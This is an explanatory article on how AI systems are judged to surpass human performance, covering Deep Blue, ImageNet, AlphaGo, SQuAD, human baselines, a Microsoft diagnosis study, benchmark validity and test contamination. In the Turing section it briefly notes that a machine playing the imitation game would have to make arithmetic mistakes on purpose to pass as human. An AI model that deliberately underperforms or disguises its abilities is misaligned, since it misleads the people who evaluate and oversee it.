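# Surpassing human performance as a milestone for AI

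## Background on machines that beat people

Surpassing human performance means getting better results than people do at a task. For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), the public and many researchers have used it to judge how far machines have come. It is an odd measure, because pocket calculators have done long division faster and more reliably than anyone alive for about half a century, and nobody lists that among the milestones of AI. By contrast, the EBSCO reference article *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* calls an IBM computer's 1997 defeat of the world chess champion a significant milestone in AI, and Google called its own program's 2016 win at Go a major one.

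Arithmetic may have stopped looking like intelligence once machines could do it. Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, says this happens to everything AI achieves, and repeats the researchers' joke that "AI" stands for "Almost Implemented". People may be moving the goalposts, or they may have guessed wrong about what a skill requires and then corrected the guess. Either way, the significance of each victory depends heavily on what it was supposed to show, and people have had quite different views about that.

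### From Turing's game to Deep Blue

The best-known early test required a machine only to match a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a party game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

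Being good at arithmetic is a disadvantage for a machine in Turing's imitation game. His paper still uses "computer" for a person who calculates by following rules, and such people were slow and made mistakes. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing notes that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his arithmetic, and a machine pretending to be a man would have to make mistakes on purpose. The game therefore measures likeness to people, and a machine has to hide anything it does better than they do. But Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and mentioned that many would want to start with chess.

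Deep Blue was a chess computer that, by IBM's account, used 32 processors to evaluate 200 million positions a second. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, but won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, under standard tournament time controls. The match compared one machine with one man over six games, but many people saw it as a symbolic test of whether computers were catching up with the human mind. Weber (1997) reported in the New York Times article *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that the machine had unseated humanity, "at least temporarily", as the finest chess player on the planet.

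People at the match disagreed even about how strong Deep Blue was at chess. Weber quotes Lev Alburt, a former US champion, who called the match a show and offered to bet $10,000 that the machine would lose to Boris Gulko, a grandmaster outside the world's top fifty. Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position that turned out to be a draw, and he wanted a longer match against an opponent whose earlier games he could study. IBM retired the machine instead. Later programs settled the question. Kasparov has since written that contests between people and machines stopped being competitive soon after 1997, and that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

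It was much harder to agree on what the win meant for intelligence. That same year, AAAI, the main American association for AI research, held a workshop on the question. The titles in its *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) include "Does Deep Blue use AI?" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott rejected the popular complaint that Deep Blue only searched through moves blindly, arguing that the brain's neurons, taken one at a time, would look just as blind. McDermott still credited the machine with only a little intelligence because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won.

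John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in *AI as Sport* (1997) that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to play at this level. Early chess programs had copied some human habits, such as discarding unpromising moves without examining them, but programmers dropped those habits because raw speed won more games. McCarthy compared this to geneticists spending decades breeding fruit flies for racing, which would produce some science but mainly very fast fruit flies. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that a program would have to win by playing more cleverly. Critics have complained ever since that machine victories are too narrow and take too much computation.

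### Models that learn from examples

Deep Blue's builders, advised by hired grandmasters, put in much of its chess knowledge by hand. The machines that beat people in the 2010s got most of their knowledge from training.

A *model*, in this sense, is a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. The training software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the wanted answer, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this millions of times. The developers then release the model, and its parameters ordinarily stay fixed while people use it on new inputs. The model can use information in its current input, such as the earlier part of a conversation, but it keeps none of it afterwards unless other software stores it.

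The contest that made this method famous used photographs from *ImageNet*, a collection of more than 14 million images labelled by hand. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts, the contest was held annually from 2010. It gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million images, sorted into 1,000 categories, and scored them all on the same separate set of test images. The score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

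Early in 2015, a team at Microsoft reduced the error rate on the ImageNet image classification test to 4.94%, below the 5.1% figure for people. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the work, and its full title includes the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". The team trained each model on the full set of training images about 80 times, which took three to four weeks on eight graphics processors for the largest model. They then submitted predictions for 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers had kept secret, so memorising the training images would not help.

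The 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet came from one practised annotator; a second got 12.0%, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Kaiming He and colleagues were more careful in their paper's text than in its title, writing that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. They noted that programs were better at telling apart the dataset's 120 kinds of dog, which most people cannot do, but that theirs still made mistakes on pictures people find easy, especially where the context makes the answer clear. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the contest.

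Machines were expected to take longer to beat people at Go than at chess. A chess position offers about 40 moves and a Go position up to 361, and McCarthy pointed out in 1997 that no program could simply examine them all. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned which moves were worth examining. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) looks back on the steps in *From games to biology and beyond*. The program first trained on games between human experts until it could propose plausible moves. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it searched only the most promising lines.

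*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0, a feat that experts had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Google put the chance that a human would have played the program's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000, and Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Lee's only win depended on a move of his own with the same odds. In the post announcing the milestone, however, Google said that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off.

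The next comparison with people was in reading, on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has more than 100,000 questions about passages from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of words in the passage. For example, a program asked what causes precipitation to fall has to pick out "gravity". In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured human performance by having several paid online workers answer the same questions and checking one worker's answers against the others'. In January 2018 the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 and Microsoft scored 82.650, against a human score of 82.304. Fortune ran Bloomberg's report under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018).

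Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, concluded in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) that they were not. The answers in the reading test always appear in the passage, so a program can succeed by cutting and pasting, and one of the test's creators said that reading exercises for elementary schools are harder. The human score was included to check the quality of the questions. Full Fact called the result an academic milestone, not a practical one. Alibaba beat the human score by only 0.14 of a point, and Microsoft had beaten the human score on ImageNet by only 0.16 three years earlier.

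### Benchmarks, baselines and harnesses

ImageNet and SQuAD are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The word can also mean any standard for judging superiority. Errors in a benchmark's answer key make its scores less reliable. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the set of ImageNet images that researchers most often use for scoring and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

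A benchmark's *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on it. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* treats this baseline as the mark to beat on a series of benchmarks, from handwriting and speech recognition to mathematics and programming. Its chart places the first AI system to take each test at −100 and human performance at 0, so a system that has closed half the gap is at −50, and anything above 0 counts as better than people. The chart shows how quickly the gaps closed, but it places every human baseline at 0, whether the people tested were online workers paid by the hour or trained annotators, even though the baseline depends a good deal on who took the test and under what conditions.

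Modern tests often run a model inside a *harness*, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. A harness might let the model search the web, run code it has written, or use a calculator, which already beats people at arithmetic. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, so a score measures the model and harness together.

*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The term is partly a response to Deep Blue. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, said it caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games and wanted to return to broadly capable machines. Definitions still differ. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous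 systems that "outperform humans at most economically ...". A group at DeepMind prefers a scale of levels that goes up to "Superhuman" and rates narrow and general systems separately. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the magazine that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or anywhere else.

As of late 2026, AI models score above people on many tests. Hassabis reports that a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, and AI models have since solved famous open problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. AI models still fail at some routine office work, but in September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that human-level general intelligence had arrived or was arriving.

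Whether a machine has surpassed people depends on the standard, and there are four main candidates. The first is task performance, which means getting better results than people on a stated task, as a calculator does on sums. The second is learning efficiency, or how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for what it already knew or had built in. The third is generality, the breadth of tasks that a single system can do or learn to do. The fourth is superiority at paid work and research, which means doing better than people at the jobs employers pay for and at discovering things nobody yet knows.

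## What superhuman performance means

People often call a machine *superhuman* when it meets the standard of task performance. This looks like the easiest of the four standards to apply, but the result depends on which people and tasks are chosen, how much time and money each side may spend, what tools it may use, and whether the machine's average or worst result counts. Many of the AI systems that people have called superhuman meet the standard under some of these choices but not others.

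### The missing details

An AI might be compared with typical adults, typical experts, the best person alive, a team, or humanity as a whole, including all its accumulated knowledge. CheXNet, a 2017 program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its study and worse than the fourth. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so CheXNet was presumably better at this than about 99% of humanity. Headline writers can choose the most favorable of these descriptions without being inaccurate.

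Suppose five people take a test of 100 questions and score 60, 70, 80, 90 and 99, and a machine scores 85.

| Whom the machine has to beat | Human score | Is 85 superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| The median person | 80 | Yes |
| The average of all five | 79.8 | Yes |
| The average of the top two, counted as the experts | 94.5 | No |
| The best person | 99 | No |
| All five, voting on each question | about 95.5 | No |
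| All five, if they can always tell which of their answers is right | 99 or 100 | No |

The voting score assumes that the questions are yes-or-no and that people make mistakes independently. It is below 99 because the four weaker members sometimes outvote the best one, so a team's score depends on how its members work together as well as on who they are. The machine's maker could truthfully advertise it as better than the average person even though it had not reached expert level.

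Changing the task can also change the winner. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat a top professional team in 2019, but the match allowed only a small share of the game's characters, so it was a somewhat different game from the one the professionals had spent years practising.

Whether an AI system is better than people can also depend on cost. In late 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, while paid online workers averaged about 64% on a similar set. To get that score, o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of roughly $3,000 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Despite o3's higher score, hiring people would have made more economic sense.

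The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised to far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom was describing something far beyond a high test score, but the distinction is useful for tests too, because it suggests what people would need in order to catch up. If a machine wins only because it is fast, people can match it when given more time. If it wins because thousands of copies share the work, a large enough organisation might match it. If it wins because it has better ideas, neither more time nor more people would help much.

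An AI can also perform well on average but fail badly in some situations. An online forum question, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat Serral, then the top human player, in a best-of-five match, but a person could still beat it with tactics designed to exploit its weaknesses. One reply compares an AI that wins 95% of its games with a top human who wins 90%. The AI is better unless opponents can steer the game into the situations that make up the other 5%, in which case they can beat it repeatedly.

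Similarly, the machine that scored 85 might have made all 15 of its mistakes on questions that all five people got right. Someone who knew this could set a test of only those questions, on which the machine would score zero and even the weakest person would score 100%. This hardly matters for a quiz, but it matters a good deal for a program that screens payments for fraud, because fraudsters will look for the cases it gets wrong.

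### How human baselines go wrong

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that gave a human baseline and 305 that did not.

Where a human baseline exists, it is often weak. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI testing in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the faults Wei's team documented, which include small convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. A *convenience sample* is made up of people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, the researchers' own collaborators or online workers.

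The human baseline can change a lot depending on which people the researchers recruit. With only the first three of the five test-takers, it would be 70, and the machine would lead by 15 points. With only the last three, it would be almost 90, and the machine would be behind. Even with all five, the usual 95% confidence interval for the population average runs from about 61 to 99. Five people are therefore too few to show whether the machine's score of 85 is above or below that average, and a chart with a single line at 79.8 marked "human performance" would hide this uncertainty.

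Language models passed the human score on SQuAD and later on SuperGLUE, a newer collection of language tests. By 2023, some people were calling tasks "solved". Critics in the field replied that the benchmarks were seriously flawed as comparisons between people and machines, and asked for fairer ones.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing conditions alone can change a human baseline in visual question answering, where a person or model answers a question about a picture. They first read the reports that introduced 101 such benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and about 28 more gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

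Kang and colleagues then tested people. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two possible answers, and collected responses under four conditions. People saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. People who saw the picture briefly and read the question only afterward got 66.9% right, while those who also read the question beforehand and had unlimited time got 81.0%. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points.

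The researchers put the same questions to 20 AI models. Thirteen beat the people who had only glimpsed the pictures, and six beat those who had read the question first and looked at their own pace. So seven models were superhuman by the first comparison but not the second, and most benchmark reports leave out how the people were tested. The newest models in the set, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, beat both groups.

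Even the more generous condition understated what people can do. One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large photographs, and its creators had reported a human score of 98.95%. In the new experiment, people scored only 60.6% on a sample of its questions, even with unlimited time and only two answer choices. Kang and colleagues suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen without zoom. They recommend letting people read the question first and look at the image for as long as they want, since this is closest to how models take the test, but they warn against treating the result as the limit of human ability.

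*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for AI companies that test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It points out that companies' reports may describe a model as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. Under the standard, a company would report who the people were, how it recruited them, how it got them to perform, what they scored and how their test differed from the model's. A company with no human baseline would explain why and offer another comparison. This would help readers recognize a weak baseline, though it would not make the baseline stronger.

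### A scale based on everyone

Romero and colleagues want to replace the single human score with a scale that places each test question according to how many of the world's people could answer it. A machine's results would then show roughly how rare its performance is among people, and no one would have to decide which group counts as "human level".

If *p* is the share of the world's population that would get a question right, the question's difficulty level is

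*L* = −log*ᴮ*(*p*),

where the base *B* sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0. One that a tenth of humanity can answer is at level 1, one that a hundredth can answer is at level 2, and level 5 means one person in 100,000. A machine that reliably answers questions up to level 2 but no further is doing something that about 1% of people can do.

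Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of the whole world, so the researchers had to estimate *p*. They began with public tests for which the share of people answering each question correctly is known. Two were PISA and TIMSS, the large international school assessments. The others were ICAR, a set of open reasoning tests; a timed reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study; and ReliabilityBench, which was built for language models but has human results. They used only text questions.

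A language model then rated each question's demands in 18 respects, including reasoning, attention and knowledge. Next, the researchers told a language model who had taken the test and what share of them got each question right, and asked it to estimate the share for the whole world population. A mathematics question that 60% of 15-year-old pupils can answer might be harder for people in general, because many adults have forgotten the method or never learned it. The model had to allow for this, as well as for age, health, language and access to schooling.

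The researchers could not check the estimates for the whole world, so they tested the method on a smaller version of the problem. They gave the models the results of one group, such as the younger test-takers, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the one group gave an average error of nearly 7 points.

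On TIMSS, which covers pupils in many countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. They had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true figures, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted group results, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the ranking of questions worse. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because getting from a few tested groups to all of humanity is much more like the TIMSS problem than the ICAR one. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that errors grew with cultural distance, but they think better models and data could plausibly close the gap.

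The rating scheme that Romero and colleagues borrowed assumed that each level was ten times rarer than the one below it, whatever the skill. They estimated that the real factor was about 32 for handling large volumes of material, 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it was close to 1, so people were almost as likely to answer the questions rated as harder correctly. A machine at level 4 in both attention and comprehension would therefore be exceptional at attention but ordinary at comprehension. With the scales adjusted, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other skills.

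These scales are still unreliable at the hard end. The data contain far more easy questions than hard ones, as one would expect from school tests, and a test written for 15-year-olds can do little to distinguish a good mathematician from a great one. The scales are most useful for comparing machines with ordinary people, but AI models are now good enough that many current disputes are about how they compare with experts.

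### Microsoft's diagnosis study

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of an AI system that diagnoses patients. Microsoft announced it in the post *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported the figures given here in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and web search. On cases from US emergency admissions, which are more typical of everyday medicine, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

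These are big gaps, much bigger than the fractions of a point by which AI beat humans in the headline ImageNet and SQuAD results. The evaluation was also more realistic than most. Earlier medical benchmarks usually gave a model all the facts at once and asked for the answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to stop. A second AI model held the case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If the file had no result for a requested test, that model made up a plausible one, so that a missing result would not reveal that the test was irrelevant. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and counted it as correct if the patient's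 care would have stayed largely the same.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is a harness around an ordinary language model. It has the model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom keeps a list of likely diseases while another argues against the favourite and a third objects to expensive tests. The system keeps updating its theories and plans as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In the 2025 version, the harness added little accuracy to the best model, OpenAI's o3, which got 78.6% by itself and 81.9% with the panel. The panel mainly reduced the average cost of tests, from $7,850 a case to $4,735. A cheaper setting got 79.9% for about $2,400, less than the physicians spent.

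The physicians in that version were 21 doctors practising in the United States or Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They used the same text chat as the AI. They had no time limit for a case, but the researchers asked them to complete as many as they could, and they spent about 12 minutes on each. They averaged 19.9%, and the best of them got 41%. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the main AI scores covered all 304. The AI tended to do better on those 56, so this difference did not inflate its lead.

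The bigger objection in 2025 was that the physicians couldn't look things up, as doctors at work can. The researchers had told them not to use search engines or any other online source of medical information, a sensible precaution because the cases are on the internet and a search might have turned up the answer. The version in Science addresses the objection directly. 박 reports that physicians without references got 22% of cases right, that textbooks and web search added 14 points, and that the AI still got more than twice as many cases right as the physicians who had them.

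A stronger objection is that all the physicians were generalists. 박 cites the technology site TechCrunch, which pointed out that specialists or a team of doctors would take on such cases in a real hospital. Nori and colleagues also wrote that no single doctor should be expected to master the full range of these cases, and asked whether AI should instead be compared with a hospital-like team. This matters because the system itself simulates a team, while the doctors it was compared with worked alone. Its most accurate setting in 2025 ran several panels in parallel and used another panel to choose among their answers.

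The very hard cases include a team result in a sense, because the answer key comes from the published cases, and so from the doctors who worked out what was wrong with those patients. Scoring these doctors at 100% would bias the comparison against the machine, since they had as long as they needed and the journal picked cases with an established diagnosis. But a system marked against their conclusions can at best equal them.

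"Superhuman" is a fair description of MAI-DxO if it means more accurate than individual generalists on simulated cases, even when the generalists have reference books and the web. The emergency cases make this more convincing, since in 2025 the researchers could not tell whether the advantage would carry over to common illnesses. It did, though it narrowed from 47 points to 33. The study did not compare the system with specialists or hospital teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

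### When nobody can mark the answers

All the comparisons so far depend on someone knowing the right answer or on a contest with a winner. Without either, it is hard to tell a machine that is slightly better than people from one that is vastly better. Manheim illustrates this with chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. In 1970, having grandmasters grade a chess program's moves would have been a sensible way to measure its ability, and the method would have worked well for decades. By the late 1990s it would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters liked were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later, grandmasters might have given a brilliant move a bad grade because none of them could see the point of it.

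Chess ratings can measure how far programs have surpassed humans, because programs can play each other. The ratings depend only on results, and a 400-point gap means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many game points as the weaker one. Estimates put Deep Blue at about 2850, roughly level with the best human players of recent years. The strongest engines are now near 3700. Against a human rated 2837, such an engine should score more than 140 times as many game points. This figure is approximate, since engines get their ratings mainly from games against other engines, but the lead is clearly large. Manheim thinks programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to pull far ahead of the best grandmasters, which people can judge only because the programs kept playing.

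Most work has no clear result, like checkmate in chess, that shows who did better. When the best people and the best machines all get full marks on an exam, the exam cannot show which is better, and a harder one needs somebody who can write and mark it. This is less of a problem in mathematics than in most subjects, because people can check a proof they could not have found. But even a proof of a famous open problem does not measure how far ahead of people a machine is, whereas a chess rating does.

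The scale that Romero and colleagues propose also can't rank problems that no human can solve. With a base of 10, a question that only one of the world's roughly eight billion people could answer would be at about level 9.9. If nobody can answer it, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level, so the scale can't distinguish a problem just beyond the best living person from one far beyond everybody.

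In some fields, a better machine could score lower than one that always agrees with the experts. Manheim imagines an AI that detects cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see any. If the answer key comes from radiologists, the detection counts as a false alarm. A visible tumour a year later would show that the machine was right, but only if someone went back and checked the old scan.

Superhuman performance is even harder to confirm in treatment. Suppose an AI correctly recommends a drug that the guidelines warn against. Manheim expects people to reject the advice as a mistake and never find out that it was right. A randomised trial could in principle show this, since researchers can count survivors without understanding why the treatment works. But doctors would first have to agree to give patients a drug they believe is harmful, and an ethics committee with no evidence beyond the AI's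 recommendation would probably refuse to approve the trial.

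## Whether a higher score shows a greater ability

When a machine beats a fair human baseline on a test with a reliable answer key, it has certainly done better on those questions. Headlines tend to go further and report that computers now read or diagnose better than people. That is a claim about an *ability*, a lasting capacity that should also show up on questions outside the test, and it takes an argument to get there:

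1. The machine outscores people on a test.
2. The test measures an ability in people.
3. The test measures the same ability in machines.
4. Therefore the machine has more of that ability than people have.

Anyone can check the first premise by comparing the scores. The second is often reasonable for tests that schools and employers have used for a long time, because they have had many chances to see how high scorers do afterwards. None of that experience concerns machines, so the third premise, on which the argument mostly depends, needs evidence of its own. A person who could multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head would probably be good at other kinds of mathematics too, but a pocket calculator that passes the same test can't do algebra.

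The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made the same point about AI in general, according to the blog post *Performance and Competence*. If a person does one intellectually sophisticated thing well, we can reasonably assume they can do many others, but Brooks argues that we can't assume this about a machine.

In 2024 the journal Nature ran a headline saying that AI now beat humans at basic tasks, based on benchmarks in areas such as reading comprehension and image classification. Melanie Mitchell disputed the headline in a post titled *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*. She argues that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. A name such as "reading comprehension" reflects what the benchmark's makers hoped to test.

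Mitchell gives four reasons why a higher score may not show a greater ability. The system may have trained on the test questions themselves, or it may reuse patterns from very similar questions it trained on. It may exploit accidental clues in the questions. And its score may not predict success in the real world the way a person's does. One program that was good at identifying skin cancers in photographs relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to have one. A dermatologist with the same score could presumably diagnose patients without that clue.

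People take shortcuts too. Pupils memorise past papers and guess at multiple-choice questions, and their guesses count towards the human baseline. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often score machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. This is a fair complaint, so finding a shortcut is not enough to dismiss a machine's score. The shortcut's importance depends on how well it works outside the test. Nobody had thought to look for the ruler, whereas teachers usually know which tricks pupils use and can write questions to defeat them.

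### Performance and competence

A test can also make a machine look worse than it is. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone draws on a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the difference with a student who performs well without competence by cheating and a competent student who performs badly because they panic in the exam.

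When someone may have failed a test for a reason other than lack of ability, psychologists remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated unsupported, which suggests that they expected things to fall. The same approach can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

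Firestone wants the same treatment for machines, and describes several cases from image recognition. Some programs confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Those programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "none of these", so the mistake is less bizarre than it looks. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from the same kind of list, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance. In another study, researchers altered a picture of a cat until it fooled programs that saw it through a simulated human retina. The altered picture had doglike features, and people who saw it briefly also took it for a dog.

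For some other failures, Firestone found no unfair test condition that explained the result. In one case, nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when they had to say whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The researchers who ran that test attributed the failure to a basic limit of networks that pass information in one direction only. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) later questioned such explanations, finding that visual reasoning might not require feedback. So even a real failure may be specific to the networks tested rather than shared by all networks of that kind.

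Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no such preparation. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

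A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to settle. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. One team found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Mitchell and a colleague then found that shuffling the alphabet lowered the models' scores, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first team replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep count, but can look back at the alphabet as they go. The disagreement is partly about whether keeping count is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate skill that the puzzle happens to require.

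The distinction shouldn't excuse every failure. Someone defending the machine should have to name the obstacle and show that the score improves without it. The babies' scores improved in this way, but Nim's didn't. Successes can be tested similarly. A critic who thinks a machine is relying on rulers in the images can crop them out and see whether the score falls.

The critic has to show more than that the machine works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf compare a program that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. Only the second can add, because the first fails on any sum missing from its table. This is true even if no person has ever added the way the second program does. The third premise therefore requires the machine's method to work about as widely as ours, but it doesn't require the machine to think like us.

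### Who decides the right answer

Sometimes the second premise fails before any machine takes the test. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 30 questions from each of nine published benchmarks on subjects such as irony, dark humour, morality and other people's beliefs. Each question had a single official answer. The researchers recruited 117 people online, who rated each answer option from 0 to 100 and then said how confident they were. This produced 2,685 responses, about ten per question.

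The participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. Agreement was 88% on simple ethical questions but 45% on a benchmark about telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, where random guessing would give 50%. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labeled unsupportive in that benchmark, but the participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

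A machine that scored 90% on that benchmark would be 45 points ahead of people, but only at agreeing with whoever wrote the labels. Superhuman performance is hard to define here, since whether a remark is supportive surely depends a good deal on how people take it. Ying and colleagues distinguish *human-level* systems, which match people's accuracy, from *human-like* ones, which also share people's doubts, disagreements and mistakes. For questions with no objectively correct answer, they suggest comparing machines with the whole spread of human answers.

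The 69.7% figure shouldn't be applied to benchmarks in general, because Ying and colleagues deliberately picked subjective topics. They also had to convert positions on a scale into right and wrong answers, which may have turned some slight leanings into errors. But confusion alone doesn't explain the participants' answers, since many were confident in their middling ratings, and on some irony questions people confidently chose opposite ends of the scale.

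Ying and colleagues also discuss a test that works well for children but may not for machines. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Psychologists use the test to find out when children begin to understand that other people can hold false beliefs. Some researchers have concluded from similar stories that language models can understand other minds. But the test is famous, so the story and its answer are probably in the models' training text. Understanding other minds also involves much more than recognizing false beliefs, and one review counted 220 tasks and measures that psychologists have used to study it.

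Psychologists say that a test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality it claims to measure. Benchmark makers often don't try to show that their tests do. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the review *Measuring what Matters* also found that more than half of the 445 benchmarks it covered either used a contested definition of what they were testing or gave none. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that the test was valid.

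### Questions the model has seen before

*Contamination* means that a model's training data include the test. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right. Its score is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If *c* is 45% and *a* is 70%, the model scores 83.5%. It would seem to beat people who score 80%, but on questions that were new to everyone it would score ten points lower than they would.

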